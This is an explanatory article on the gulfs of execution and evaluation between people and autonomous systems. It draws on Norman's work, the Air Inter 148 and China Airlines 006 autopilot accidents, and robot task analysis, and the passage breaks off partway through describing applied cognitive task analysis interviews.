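# Gulfs of execution and evaluation between human operators and autonomous systems

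## What the two gulfs are

The gulf of execution and the gulf of evaluation are terms from the study of human-computer interaction. The gulf of execution is the distance between a person's goal and the form in which they must give it to a system. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what the system shows and what the person must know to judge whether it met the goal. A cook who cannot work out which of four unlabelled buttons sets the oven timer faces a gulf of execution. If the oven then displays "2" and the cook cannot tell whether that means two minutes or two hours, the cook faces a gulf of evaluation.

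Both terms come from cognitive scientists working in San Diego in the mid-1980s. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, used them to explain why some computer programs feel natural and others tedious. Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, built a wider account of human action around them and credited Hutchins and Hollan with the image of a gulf. Their examples were mostly things like text editors, spreadsheets and bathroom taps, which do one small thing at a time when somebody operates them. An autonomous system, such as an aircraft autopilot, a household robot or an AI program that writes software, chooses its own steps towards a goal that a person has set, so it does much more between the instruction and the result. Its users still have to state a goal and judge the result, so both gulfs remain, though either may become narrower or wider.

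### Goals and controls

Norman traced the gulfs to a mismatch between people's goals, which are psychological, and a machine's controls and states, which are physical. Someone running a bath cares about how much water comes out and how warm it is. Traditional plumbing has a hot tap and a cold tap, and neither alone controls either quantity. If hot water flows at rate *h* and cold water at rate *c*, the total flow is *h* + *c*, while the temperature depends on the ratio of *h* to *c*. To warm the bath without changing the flow, the bather has to open the hot tap and close the cold one by the same amount at the same time. The bather also has to know which tap is which and which way each one turns. If the taps have separate spouts, the bather also has trouble feeling whether the mixture is right, which is a problem of evaluation. A single-lever mixer tap removes most of these difficulties, because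 moving the lever in one direction changes the flow and moving it in another changes the temperature. But it hides the mechanism, and Norman thought first-time users would find it a little harder to understand.

His own refrigerator was worse. It had one control labelled "freezer" and another labelled "fresh food", but the two interacted, probably because the machine had a single cooling unit and a single thermostat. According to the instructions, he had to wait 24 hours after each adjustment. By then he no longer remembered exactly what he had done, so he learned little from the result. Such delays widen the gulf of evaluation even when the final state is easy to read, and they affect anyone who leaves a machine to work alone for hours.

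### The seven stages of action

Norman divided the process of pursuing a goal and finding out whether it has been met into seven stages. One stage is the goal itself, which belongs to neither gulf because the gulf of execution starts from it and the gulf of evaluation leads back to it. Of the other six stages, three cross the gulf of execution and three cross the gulf of evaluation. His later book for general readers, Norman (2013), *The Design of Everyday Things Revised and Expanded Edition*, uses plainer names for the same seven stages. The right-hand column of the table follows Norman's example of a person who has printed a draft letter on an early word-processing system and dislikes how it looks.

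| Stage in 1986 | Name in 2013 | Gulf | The letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishing the goal | Goal | Neither | Send a letter that looks right |
| Forming the intention | Plan | Execution | Change indented paragraphs to block paragraphs |
| Specifying the action sequence | Specify | Execution | Work out the keystrokes that replace one formatting code with another |
| Executing the action | Perform | Execution | Type them |
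| Perceiving the system state | Perceive | Evaluation | Look at the new printout |
| Interpreting the state | Interpret | Evaluation | See that the paragraphs are now blocks |
| Evaluating the state against the goal | Compare | Evaluation | Decide whether the letter looks better |

The process was less tidy than the table suggests. The writer at first intended only to improve the letter's appearance, and had to work out how to get from that goal to paragraph styles, and from paragraph styles to the formatting codes to type. The file on the screen showed those codes instead of a finished page, so to check the result the writer had to form another intention, to format and print the file. Evaluation can thus require execution of its own, and a person in a hurry may skip the evaluation.

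Norman called his seven-stage theory approximate and mentioned that he had counted four stages in earlier talks. People skip stages, repeat them and take them out of order. They can also begin with evaluation, as people supervising autonomous systems often do. An operator monitoring a complex process has no particular action in mind until an indicator drifts out of range or an alarm sounds. The operator then has to perceive and interpret the machine's state before forming a goal, and must later check both whether the diagnosis was right and whether the remedy worked.

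The 2013 book adds an example of evaluation failing partway through a task. Norman's landlady could not open the drawer of an old metal filing cabinet, so Norman tried twisting and pushing the front panel. He could see that the drawer was still shut, but he could hardly tell whether he was getting closer to opening it. He finally hit the cabinet, and the drawer opened. He decided "without any evidence" that the blow had jarred the mechanism into place.

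### Semantic and articulatory distance

Each gulf has two parts, semantic distance and articulatory distance. Hutchins and his co-authors distinguished them by treating every set of controls and displays as a language. A turn of a steering wheel, a typed command and the position of a needle on a dial are all expressions in such languages, and every expression has a meaning and a physical form. Semantic distance is the amount of translation between the user's concepts and the meanings the interface can express or display. Articulatory distance is the amount of translation between those meanings and their physical form, such as working out which keys to press for a command or what a mark on the screen stands for.

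The two distances correspond to stages in each gulf. In the gulf of execution, a person crosses the semantic distance by forming an intention that the system can carry out, then the articulatory distance by specifying the actions that express it. In the gulf of evaluation, the person crosses them in reverse order, first interpreting the form of the output to find its meaning, then evaluating that meaning in relation to the goal.

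Hutchins and colleagues proposed two tests of semantic distance: whether the user can say something in the language at all, and whether the user can say it concisely. A language can pass the first test and badly fail the second. For example, a Turing machine, a very simple abstract computer, can carry out any computation, but its programmer has to break every task into tiny operations on symbols. The computer scientist Alan Perlis called this the "Turing tar-pit", where a programmer can do anything in principle but anything worth doing is hard.

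The paper's example of semantic distance in evaluation comes from Steamer, a program that teaches people how a ship's steam plant works. A user wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises, but the meter shows only the current level. To find the rate after an adjustment, the user must read the meter, wait, read it again and calculate. Suppose the level is 40 centimetres at the first reading and 46 centimetres two minutes later. The rate is then (46 − 40) ÷ 2, or 3 centimetres a minute. The user has to repeat this process after the next adjustment. The readings contain the answer, but the display is in terms of level and the goal is in terms of rate. A second version of the display shows the rate of change directly, so the user no longer has to calculate it.

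That display would be less useful to someone who was only worried that the tank might overflow. The distance always depends on the task as well as the interface, which the paper also illustrates with musical instruments. A piano is more direct than a violin for sounding a middle C, because the player only has to find one key. The violin is more direct for shaping a note with vibrato, because a pianist acts on the strings through a hammer mechanism.

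Articulatory distance can vary while the meaning stays the same. A table of numbers and a moving graph may give the same information about a changing quantity, but only the graph's climbing line resembles an increase. Moving a cursor with a mouse is direct because the hand's movement resembles the cursor's.

*Computation via Direct Manipulation* (Norman and Hutchins, 1988) describes an experiment in which each of two drawing programs was short on one of the two distances and long on the other. Their colleague Miriam Schustack gave people a series of pictures to copy with one of the programs, which could do almost the same things. In the visual program, users worked with a mouse, saw all the possible actions on the screen and watched each change as they made it. In the other, users wrote a script in a command language and saw the picture only after running it. The first picture, a plain circle,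 took users of the command language about half an hour and users of the visual program close to five minutes. The visual program remained faster over the series as a whole, but the command users produced more accurate copies. They could make fine corrections safely, whereas users of the visual program risked spoiling a nearly finished picture and tended to stop when it was good enough. Placing text labels was also easier by command. Norman and Hutchins concluded that the visual program had a short referential distance (their new name for articulatory distance) but, for precise work, a long semantic one, and that the command language had the reverse. Their account gives no number of participants, so the direction of these differences is more reliable than their size. Still, the results are a reason not to judge an interface by how quickly a newcomer gets a first result out of it.

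### Two ways to shorten a gulf

The designer can reduce the distance by moving the system towards the user, or the user can reduce it by moving towards the system.

A designer does the former by building a language in the terms of the task, which the machine translates into low-level operations. The rate display does the same for output. A specialised language makes the things its designer foresaw easy to say, but tasks that do not fit its terms may be difficult or impossible to express. Norman compared such tools to an apple-peeler, which does its one job well and has few other uses. Some designers have tried to avoid this trade-off by letting users add their own operations to a general system. The programming language Lisp and the operating system Unix both grew this way, and Hutchins and his co-authors described the results as massive systems that were hard to learn, with so much documentation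 that not even the experts knew everything in them. Users have less translating to do once they find the right function, but they have to know that it exists.

Users can also shorten the distance themselves by learning to think about the task in the system's terms, which goes deeper than memorising commands. However, a person who comes to think in a specialised language may never form the intentions that the language makes hard to carry out.

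Practice can make an interface feel direct without narrowing the gulfs. The 1985 paper discusses this in a section headed "Automated Behavior Does Not Reduce Semantic Distance", where "automated behavior" refers to the practised actions of people, not to automatic machines. It describes an expert user of the text editor vi who said he had only to think "delete that word" and his fingers typed "dw". The command felt completely direct to him, but it was as far from his intention as when he was a beginner, and he had merely memorised it. The paper objects that this feeling "gives the system credit for the work the user has done". Experts' satisfaction with an interface is therefore weak evidence that its gulfs are narrow.

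The 1985 paper was mainly about direct manipulation, one attempt to narrow both gulfs together. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had coined the term for systems with three properties: the object of interest stays in view, the user acts on it physically or with labelled buttons instead of typing complex syntax, and each action is quick, reversible and immediately visible in its effect. In the paper's example, an analyst plots some data, sees that the points fall into two clusters, circles one and analyses it separately. The paper argued that short distances alone do not explain the appeal of such a program. Most earlier interfaces worked like a conversation, in which the user tells an intermediary what should happen and the intermediary reports back. Under direct manipulation, the interface behaves like a small world in which the user acts, and output on the screen can serve as part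 of the next input. The paper called the resulting feeling "direct engagement".

They acknowledged that this kind of interface has limits. A script is better for repetitive jobs. Users have difficulty pointing at a whole class of objects, or at a variable, when the screen shows only individual things. Precision depends on the user's hand. The interface also cannot help a person who does not understand the subject, because the difficulty then lies in the task.

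### What autonomy changes

Direct manipulation works because the user sees the effect of each small action and can correct it. Someone who hands a task to an autonomous system gives up much of that, because the system chooses the small actions and the user may see few of them. The interface is again something like a conversation with an intermediary, but the user has far less to specify. In 1986, Norman wanted this kind of help with a computer game for building pinball tables. He enjoyed the game, but his own tables never worked, and he wished for tools that would "do as I am intending, not as I am doing". He also foresaw that intelligent tools that give no indication of how they operate can leave the user feeling like a bystander, a concern he later developed into an argument about automation in general.

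To do what a person intends, a system has to fill in steps that the person never stated. Leahy and Siu (2024), in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, distinguished three ways of giving a task to a person or a robot: explicit instructions, demonstrations, and expectations that both sides already share. The last of these is where people and robots differ most. Asked to "bring me some milk", a person looks in the refrigerator, and if there is no refrigerator in sight, goes to find the kitchen. A robot can do the same only if something in it connects milk with refrigerators and refrigerators with kitchens. Unstated limits matter as much as unstated steps. A person who sees a sleeping baby will move quietly without being told, while for a robot somebody has to make the limit explicit. The shorter the request, the more of the task rests on expectations of this kind. A request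 in ordinary words may therefore seem to have closed the gulf of execution when most of the translation has only moved out of the user's sight. (Writers on generative AI have since proposed additions to the original pair of gulfs.)

Leahy and Siu also observed that people convey their goals to an autonomous system twice. During design, future users explain what they need to developers, the people who build or program the system. During operation, an operator conveys a goal to the machine through the interface the developers provided. The operator is the person who sets the system's task and is responsible for the result while it runs. The same person may fill these roles. Scholtz (2003), in *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*, noted that robotics experts had developed most ways of interacting with robots for other robotics experts, and called for designs that would suit people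 who know the work but not the robot.

When developers and operators are different people, they communicate mostly through the product. Norman described how this works for ordinary machines. The designer has one mental model of the system, and the user, who never sees that model, forms another from what Norman called the system image, which includes the controls, displays, manual and error messages. With an autonomous system, the designer's model also covers what the machine should do when an instruction leaves something unspecified. If the system image doesn't show those choices, the operator will probably discover them from their consequences.

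Engineers try to settle such matters early by writing a specification, a statement of what the system must do that is precise enough to build from or check against. Verification is checking that the system meets its specification. Validation is checking that the specification, and the system built to it, match what people want. Both are ways of crossing the gulf of evaluation. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with the usual short version of the distinction, from 1984: in validation an engineer asks "am I building the right product?" and in verification "am I building the product right?" According to *Product Verification*, part of NASA's guidance for its engineers, a product's developer often carries out the verification, and engineers or technicians generally run the tests in a controlled environment. Validation tests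 use realistic or simulated conditions to find out how well the product serves typical users.

Suppose a company builds a household robot to fetch things. Its developers interview parents and write a specification that requires the robot to find a requested item and bring it within three minutes, without spilling it or bumping into anyone. The robot meets every requirement in several hundred trials in a test kitchen and passes verification. One evening, a mother operating the robot at home asks it for some milk, and the noise of its motors wakes the baby in the next room.

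The robot has done what its specification required. None of the parents mentioned noise in the interviews, because a human helper would not have needed telling, and the developers did not think to ask. The next evening, the mother could add "without waking the baby", but this will help only if the developers have given the robot a way to turn those words into limits on speed and sound. She also has a problem of evaluation. When the robot reports that it has finished, she can see the milk, but she cannot see from her chair whether the robot left the refrigerator door open. More trials in the test kitchen would not have exposed the noise problem, because the specification gave the engineers no noise requirement to check, but a validation trial in a family's home at night might have.

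## Two autopilot accidents: a misread setting and an unreported correction

Airline pilots have worked with autonomous systems for decades, and investigators have documented the accidents in great detail. A crew gives the autopilot a target, such as a heading or a rate of descent, and the autopilot moves the aircraft's controls to reach and hold it. In 1992, the crew of Air Inter Flight 148 probably entered a target they did not intend, which is a failure of execution. The 1985 accident on China Airlines Flight 006 involved a failure of evaluation. After an engine failed, the autopilot kept the aircraft level, and the captain did not realise how little further correction it could make.

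### One knob for two quantities

On the evening of 20 January 1992, Flight 148, an Airbus A320 travelling from Lyon to Strasbourg, flew into a mountain while descending through cloud towards the runway. Of the 96 people aboard, 87 died. The plane was descending at 3,300 feet a minute, about four times the proper rate. A French commission investigated the accident for almost two years and published its findings in the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

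A pilot could set the A320's descent as a rate in feet per minute, in vertical speed mode, or as an angle in degrees, in flight path angle mode. Both modes used the same knob and the same small display window, and a separate button switched between them. The window showed two digits in either mode, so an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "33". Each click of the knob changed the target by 0.1 degrees or 100 feet per minute, depending on the mode, so 33 clicks could produce either setting.

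An aircraft's descent rate is its ground speed multiplied by the tangent of its descent angle. At 145 knots, an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet a minute. The tangent of 3.3 degrees is about 0.058, so the aircraft should lose roughly 850 feet a minute. The table compares the two settings at that speed.

| | Angle mode | Rate mode |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in the window | 3.3 | 33 |
| Rate of descent | about 850 feet a minute | 3,300 feet a minute |
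| Angle of descent | 3.3 degrees | about 12.7 degrees |
| Height lost per nautical mile | about 350 feet | about 1,370 feet |

The commission itself put the correct rate at about 800 feet a minute. Flight 148 was flying faster than 145 knots, so its path was a little shallower than the table shows, about 11 degrees at impact.

The surviving flight-data recorder had not stored the mode or the number that the crew selected, so the investigators inferred them from the aircraft's motion. They simulated the last turn and the start of the descent in each mode and compared the results with the recording. In angle mode, even the steepest possible setting, 9.9 degrees, gave a descent of only about 3,050 feet a minute. The simulated autopilot began to ease the aircraft towards its target rate at about 1,965 feet a minute in angle mode and about 2,250 in rate mode, and the recording showed about 2,250.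 The commission concluded that the autopilot had almost certainly been in rate mode. About four minutes before the descent, while briefing his co-pilot on the approach, the captain had given the descent angle as 3.3 degrees. If he then dialled those two digits in rate mode, the autopilot would have flown the descent that the recording shows.

The commission considered two versions of this error "quite probable". In one, the captain believed that the autopilot was in angle mode, because he had forgotten to change the mode or had pressed the wrong button. In the other, he knew that it was in rate mode but dialled the digits he remembered without thinking about the unit. The commission thought a fault in the control panel very improbable but could not exclude it, because a panel on another A320 corrupted its crews' settings on three flights later that year. It said that it could not establish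 the reason for the descent "with any degree of certainty". *Airbus A320-111*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's summary of the accident, makes a stronger claim than the commission's report and says that the investigators considered the crew's error "highly probable".

Human-factors researchers call the first version a mode error, in which a person does something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. The semantic distance was short, because the captain could enter his goal in the A320 as he had formulated it, as an angle. The problem was the articulatory distance, the step from meaning to physical form, because the same hand movement could give two very different commands.

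The layout of the panel gave the captain further chances to make a mistake. The designers had paired the vertical modes with horizontal ones, so a pilot who steered by compass heading also got rate mode. Air Inter's procedures called for switching to the other pair before the last turn, but the commission thought the captain might have put this off because the air traffic controller was using radar to give him headings to follow. The mode button was in the middle of the panel. The knob was some way to the right, next to an identical button that switched the altitude reading to metres. The letters that named the mode were a third of the height of the digits. A hurried pilot could start a descent with the knob alone, setting the value and pulling the knob out in one continuous movement, and the step most easily forgotten was selecting the mode, which determined what the number meant.

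### What the crew could see

The crew had just under a minute to notice the mistake. Forty-four seconds before impact, the rate of descent passed 1,000 feet a minute, about the limit for a normal approach of this kind. The commission estimated that the vertical speed indicator turned amber about four seconds later. Its needle then stuck at the end of its scale, at 2,000 feet a minute, and the pilots could read the true rate only from two digits beside it, which again stood for hundreds of feet.

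Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain noticed that the airspeed was too high. He extended the airbrakes but did not ask why the aircraft was speeding up. Twelve seconds later, he said they would have to watch that the aircraft did not descend, so he may have begun to worry about height. At that moment the co-pilot was telling him that they were reaching the approach track, and the commission thought this probably drew his attention back to the turn.

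The flight director supported the crew's mistaken belief. It displays crossed bars that show a pilot how to steer to meet the selected targets, and the bars are centred when the aircraft is doing so. They were centred on Flight 148 because the autopilot was following the setting accurately. The instrument compared the aircraft's motion with that setting, not with the path the crew had intended. The crew could not easily check the setting either. The main flight display repeated the selected heading, speed and altitude, but not the selected rate or angle of descent. The navigation screen showed the aircraft's path over the ground in detail, but not its vertical path.

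The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's commission did not claim that the design had caused the crash. It could not show that the layout alone had led to the error or kept the crew from noticing it. It also pointed to a late change of approach, poor communication between the pilots, who talked mostly about the turn, omitted height checks, and inexperience. The captain had flown the A320 for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61. Still, the commission thought that the design made certain errors more likely under a sudden heavy workload, and that the displays worked much better for a crew who understood their situation than for one who had misjudged it.

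Tests before the A320 entered service had exposed none of this. Four crews flew 50 real flights and 20 simulated ones to show that two pilots could manage the aircraft, with deliberate malfunctions to keep them busy. Observers counted 81 errors on the real flights and 16 in the simulator, and attributed none of them to the new cockpit confusing crews about flight modes. Yet instructors saw this kind of mistake fairly often in training. Reports from airline service suggested that crews made it without noticing for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours. A320s had flown some 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992, so that rate implies around 14 such events. The 70 test flights were unlikely to include one, however realistic the conditions.

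According to the FAA, Airbus's window now shows a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute as "-3300", so a pilot can recognise the mode from the number itself. The FAA also describes the main flight display as showing the selected rate or angle, which the commission had found missing. Both changes help a pilot to detect a wrong setting, but a pilot can still make one because the rate and the angle share a knob.

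### A correction that nobody noticed

China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific on 19 February 1985 when its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three. A minute and a half later, the engine stopped burning fuel. An aircraft with more thrust on the left swings and rolls to the right. The autopilot countered the roll by turning the control wheel to the left, but it could turn the wheel only about 23 degrees and had no control over the rudder, which pilots normally use to correct uneven thrust.

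The US National Transportation Safety Board used the flight-data recorder to reconstruct what followed. The table gives the main points from its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left | 250 knots |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left | 243 knots |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left | falling |
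| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | level | falling |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right | 225 knots |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left; captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right | 221 knots |

The aircraft then rolled onto its back and dived into cloud. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft had fallen 31,500 feet in less than two and a half minutes. The forces of the dive tore pieces off the tail. Only two of the 274 people aboard suffered serious injuries.

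The crew knew about the engine failure from the start, because the flight engineer reported it. The captain told him to restart the engine, then fixed his attention on the falling airspeed. The captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster than it was doing. He had not noticed the position of the control wheel, which he did not regularly check, or the bank, although the instrument that showed it was right beside the airspeed indicator he was watching. The NTSB gave his preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and "over-reliance on the autopilot" as a contributing cause. The procedure in his training manual for an engine failure was to apply rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, then disengage the autopilot. The investigators argued that with his hands on the controls, he would probably have felt how much correction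 the aircraft needed. They made no recommendations about the design of the autopilot or anything else.

But the recording also shows how much a better display might have helped. At 10:12:30 the autopilot was using about 30% of the wheel movement available to it, and by 10:13:10 nearly 90%. A message when it reached half would have appeared at least 100 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. The captain could have worked this out from the wheel, much as an operator could work out the rate of rise from the water-tank meter. But that would have meant looking at the wheel several times, remembering its position, and knowing where the limit was.

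### Norman's argument about feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) used the China Airlines dive as the first of three cases to dispute the view that too much automation caused such accidents by taking people out of the control loop, the cycle of acting, observing the result and correcting it. Norman agreed that crews had lost touch with their aircraft but blamed a lack of feedback. He wrote the paper for a 1989 meeting of the Royal Society and published it the following year. His summary of Flight 006 is simpler than the NTSB's. He described a crew who ran out of time to find the cause of the problem, and left out that they already knew about the engine. The omission does not undermine his argument, because the crew did not know how hard the autopilot was working.

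Another of the cases, a fuel leak, fits his argument better. It comes from a report that a captain sent to NASA's confidential safety scheme in 1987. His three-engined aircraft had just levelled off at 35,000 feet when the second officer, who managed the fuel, said that the level in tank 3 was dropping even though he was feeding all three engines from tank 2. The captain sent him to the cabin to look at the wing. While he was away, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right and had the first officer switch off the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring out of one wing, the two sides were about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been compensating without alerting the crew.

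All three men could have seen the wheel turning, but none did until the fuel gauge gave them a reason to look. While he was writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA simulator. The second officer again missed the wheel, even though he had read the report of the original incident. This was a single trial, and Norman was planning a proper experiment, but it suggests that telling crews to pay more attention to the wheel would not help much.

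Norman then asked his readers to imagine a captain who either switches on the autopilot or has the first officer fly by hand. The captain is equally free of the task in both cases, and in that sense the first officer is a kind of automation. But if an engine were losing power or fuel were leaking, a first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". Even without a diagnosis, the remark would get the captain to look for a cause while there was still time, as the second officer's puzzled comment about the fuel did.

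The remaining case is meant to show that the same failure can occur without automation. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod in Massachusetts. The first officer had said that they were too low, but the captain did not reply. The captain was the president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. He often flew low and rarely answered such calls, but this time he had become incapacitated and may already have been dead. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. The other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to realise what was wrong and correct it.

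The Cape Cod crash shows that a supervisor can lose track of a flight even when a person is at the controls, but it is weaker evidence that a lack of feedback was the whole problem. The first officer's instruments showed a steep path, an excessive rate of descent and a high airspeed, and he had seen that the aircraft was low. The captain had not replied to him, but he also lacked the confidence to take over from the captain, who was his employer. Norman acknowledged this social pressure and thought that a crew who treated each other as equals would have discovered the problem.

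Flight 148, which crashed after the paper came out, gives mixed support to Norman's example of the talking first officer. The co-pilot told the captain more than once that he was turning too tightly, and the captain adjusted his heading, as Norman would have expected. But neither pilot noticed the error in the descent, and the co-pilot's talk about the turn probably helped to distract the captain from it. On Flight 006, the first officer also told the captain that the aircraft was banking to the right, but the remark came too late to be useful. By his own account, he made it at about the time the captain disconnected the autopilot, when the aircraft was already banked steeply.

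Norman thought machines don't tell people what they are doing because they can work without giving that feedback. An engineer building a device to keep an aircraft level has finished once the aircraft stays level. The crew need to know what the device is doing only because it will sometimes meet a problem it cannot handle. He therefore thought the automation of his day had the worst possible level of intelligence, an intermediate one. It was good enough to take over from people in normal conditions, but it could neither deal with every abnormality nor keep people informed as a colleague would. Designers could make it simpler or more capable, and he concluded that it was "not powerful enough".

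He admitted that nobody knew how to build the more capable kind. Any competent programmer could write a warning for excessive movement of the wheel, or for a fuel tank that was emptying when it should not, but the next accident would involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly. To handle the general case, a machine would have to understand how the aircraft's systems affected one another, recognise when its own corrections had become unusual, and alert the pilots without nagging them.

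### Can feedback be enough?

Norman was writing partly in response to Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, whose paper "Ironies of Automation" (1983) had become the standard statement of the opposing view. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch for rare failures and take over when one occurs. People are poor at both. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively monitor a display on which little happens. Skills also fade without practice, so an operator who takes over is likely to be rusty just when the task requires more skill than usual. If this is right, better displays will help only operators who are looking at them and still know what to do.

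Bainbridge and Norman agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can disguise a failure by correcting for its effects until the problem is beyond control, and she proposed that machines should watch for unusual movements. Norman accepted the critics' analyses of what automation does to people. They disagreed about how much to expect from the remedy.

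The accidents only partly support the point about monitoring, because neither crew simply dozed off in front of an uneventful display. The upset on Flight 006 came ten hours into the flight, at about 2:15 a.m. Taiwan time, and the NTSB looked for signs that boredom or fatigue had impaired the captain but found none. He was alert but busy with the wrong thing. The crew of Flight 148 had relaxed somewhat while the controller was guiding them, but were overloaded in their last minutes. A busy person who has handed over part of a task may stop checking that part. The French commission similarly argued that a pilot's mental picture of a situation filters what the pilot notices and can be "spectacularly resistant" to signs that contradict it. A display therefore needs to present the right information in a way that catches the attention of someone who is looking elsewhere and believes that all is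 well.

Skill also mattered on Flight 006. The captain had never had an engine fail in flight, though he had handled such failures on 11 simulator training flights. According to the flight recorder, he applied no rudder before he lost control. After the aircraft rolled over, both pilots became disoriented and thought their attitude instruments had broken. Neither China Airlines nor the major US airlines required simulator practice in recovering from such extreme positions. Feedback from the autopilot could not have replaced that practice, but early feedback would have reduced the skill the captain needed, because pressing a rudder pedal in level flight is much easier than recovering a 747 from a dive in cloud.

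The pilots of Flight 148 had not yet acquired these skills. The commission cited an estimate that pilots need about 800 hours to form a clear idea of what they do and do not know about a new-generation aircraft. It thought these two had too little experience to recognise immediately what the unfamiliar displays meant. This is a problem for Norman's remedy as well as for Bainbridge's trained operator, because people must also learn to read new forms of feedback.

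Norman wanted operators to receive a continual flow of unobtrusive information, more like the ordinary chatter of an experienced crew than a warning that nobody can ignore. He thought the overuse of alarms was a good example of how not to inform people. Each instrument typically had its own threshold and its own buzzer or message, regardless of what else was happening, and so many alarms were unreliable that they became a difficulty in themselves.

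The history of ground-proximity warnings, which sound when an aircraft gets dangerously close to terrain, only partly supports his view. In the five years before 1975, US airliners under full control flew into the ground or water an average of 2.8 times a year. The number fell sharply as airlines fitted the warnings between 1974 and 1976, and there were no such accidents from 1979 to 1984. The warnings may not explain the whole decline. Air Inter had tried early versions in the 1970s and decided against them because they went off at the wrong times. French rules allowed this, so Flight 148 had no ground-proximity warning.

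The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's investigators calculated that a ground proximity warning would have sounded 18 seconds before impact. Pilots took five or six seconds on average to react, and the aircraft would have needed another seven to stop descending under autopilot, leaving about five seconds to spare. The commission did not think this settled the matter, and it described two versions of the same flight. In the first, the crew had an older type of warning system that was known to give false alarms on the Strasbourg approach. It had already sounded for two minutes while they were at a safe height, and they were extremely unlikely to respond when it sounded again. In the second, the airline had adjusted its routes and speeds to eliminate the false alarms and had drilled its pilots to climb at every warning, so the crew were highly likely to respond. The final alarm came at the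 same moment in both versions, so whether it helped depended on the crew's experience with earlier alarms.

When carmakers began to automate driving, Norman returned to the dispute with a view now closer to Bainbridge's. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a talk to engineers of automated vehicles, Norman (2014) said that over fifty years of studies had shown that even highly trained people cannot monitor for long periods and then quickly take effective control. He also expected drivers' skills to deteriorate. He summarised his earlier paper as a warning that reliable automation makes its supervisors complacent, though the paper hardly mentions this.

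He was concerned largely about time. An airline crew in trouble at cruising height may have several minutes to respond and trains regularly in simulators, whereas a driver may have one or two seconds and has probably had no training since passing the driving test. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels about 90 feet a second. The captain of Flight 006 had more than three and a half minutes between the first sign of engine trouble and the loss of control, and even that was not enough for him. Feedback given to a driver as a problem occurs would therefore come too late, however clear it was.

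Norman still wanted the car to alert its driver when it was nearing the limits of its ability, and he still held that too many signals are worse than too few. He suggested signals that people can interpret without effort, such as vibrations in the steering wheel or seat when the car drifts out of its lane, and parking beeps that quicken as an obstacle gets closer. But he no longer relied on feedback alone. He also proposed "collaboration, not supervision", in which drivers would stay involved throughout by deciding where to go, when to turn and how fast to travel, while the machine did the precise steering and braking.

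This arrangement should keep people better informed, because someone who gives frequent instructions has a reason to follow their effects, but it also gives them more chances to make a mistake. The captain of Flight 148 was working in much this way, choosing headings, speeds and a descent while the autopilot flew the aircraft. He was fully occupied with directing the flight when he very probably set the wrong descent.

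## Robot task analysis: turning expert interviews into design requirements

The engineers who designed the A320's control panel decided what each knob would do years before Flight 148. Designers of autonomous systems make similar choices for future users, whose work they usually know much less well than the users do. Leahy and Siu asked how engineers learn what future users want, and why the two groups may need several rounds of building and rebuilding before they agree on a design. They proposed robot task analysis, which combines interviews with experts in the job, a list of people's unspoken expectations of one another, and a table for comparing those expectations with the parts of a proposed robot.

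### What people leave out

Symbolic instructions are the most explicit of the three ways of giving a task that Leahy and Siu distinguished. An example is a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually or until some event. A demonstration conveys some things explicitly and others implicitly. Someone who guides a robot's arm through pouring a glass of water shows it what to do, and also how far and how fast to tilt the jug, which would be tedious to write as rules.

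Shared expectations are the least explicit of the three, and mostly concern how to reach a goal rather than what the goal is. They include affordances, the uses people see in an object because they know similar ones, such as pulling a door handle. People share more of these expectations when they have more language, education and culture in common, so the engineers who must supply them to a robot may not share all the expectations of a nurse or a pilot.

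The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the same difficulty. Military plans for using a system traditionally leave many assumptions for human readers to infer, but the designer and the tester of an autonomous system need them in writing. In the guidebook's example, a robot arm must avoid objects while picking up a tool. Engineers with no expertise in autonomy may write that "the arm shall not contact objects" and that "the arm shall grasp the tool". A person would see that the tool is an exception, but taken literally the two requirements conflict. If the engineers list the objects to avoid, the list will miss whatever enters the workspace later. They may instead delete the detailed behaviour as untestable, which leaves the designer with little to work from.

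### The three interviews

Robot task analysis takes its interviews from applied cognitive task analysis, a set of methods for finding out what skilled people notice, judge and decide as they work. Militello, Hutton and colleagues developed these methods for designers of US Navy training courses (*Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, 1997). The designers were short of time and needed something easier to learn than an earlier technique, which took practice to do well and required an interviewer to explore a single incident for up to two hours.

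The new method has three parts:

- **Task diagram.** The expert divides the job into three to six steps and says which of them require difficult thinking. This usually takes 20 minutes or less and shows the interviewer where to ask more.
- **Knowledge audit.** The interviewer asks about kinds of skill that distinguish experts from novices, such as predicting what will happen, spotting anomalies, improvising and coping with the limits of equipment. For each skill, the expert gives an example from experience and explains what cues they noticed, what they did and why a novice would have found it hard.
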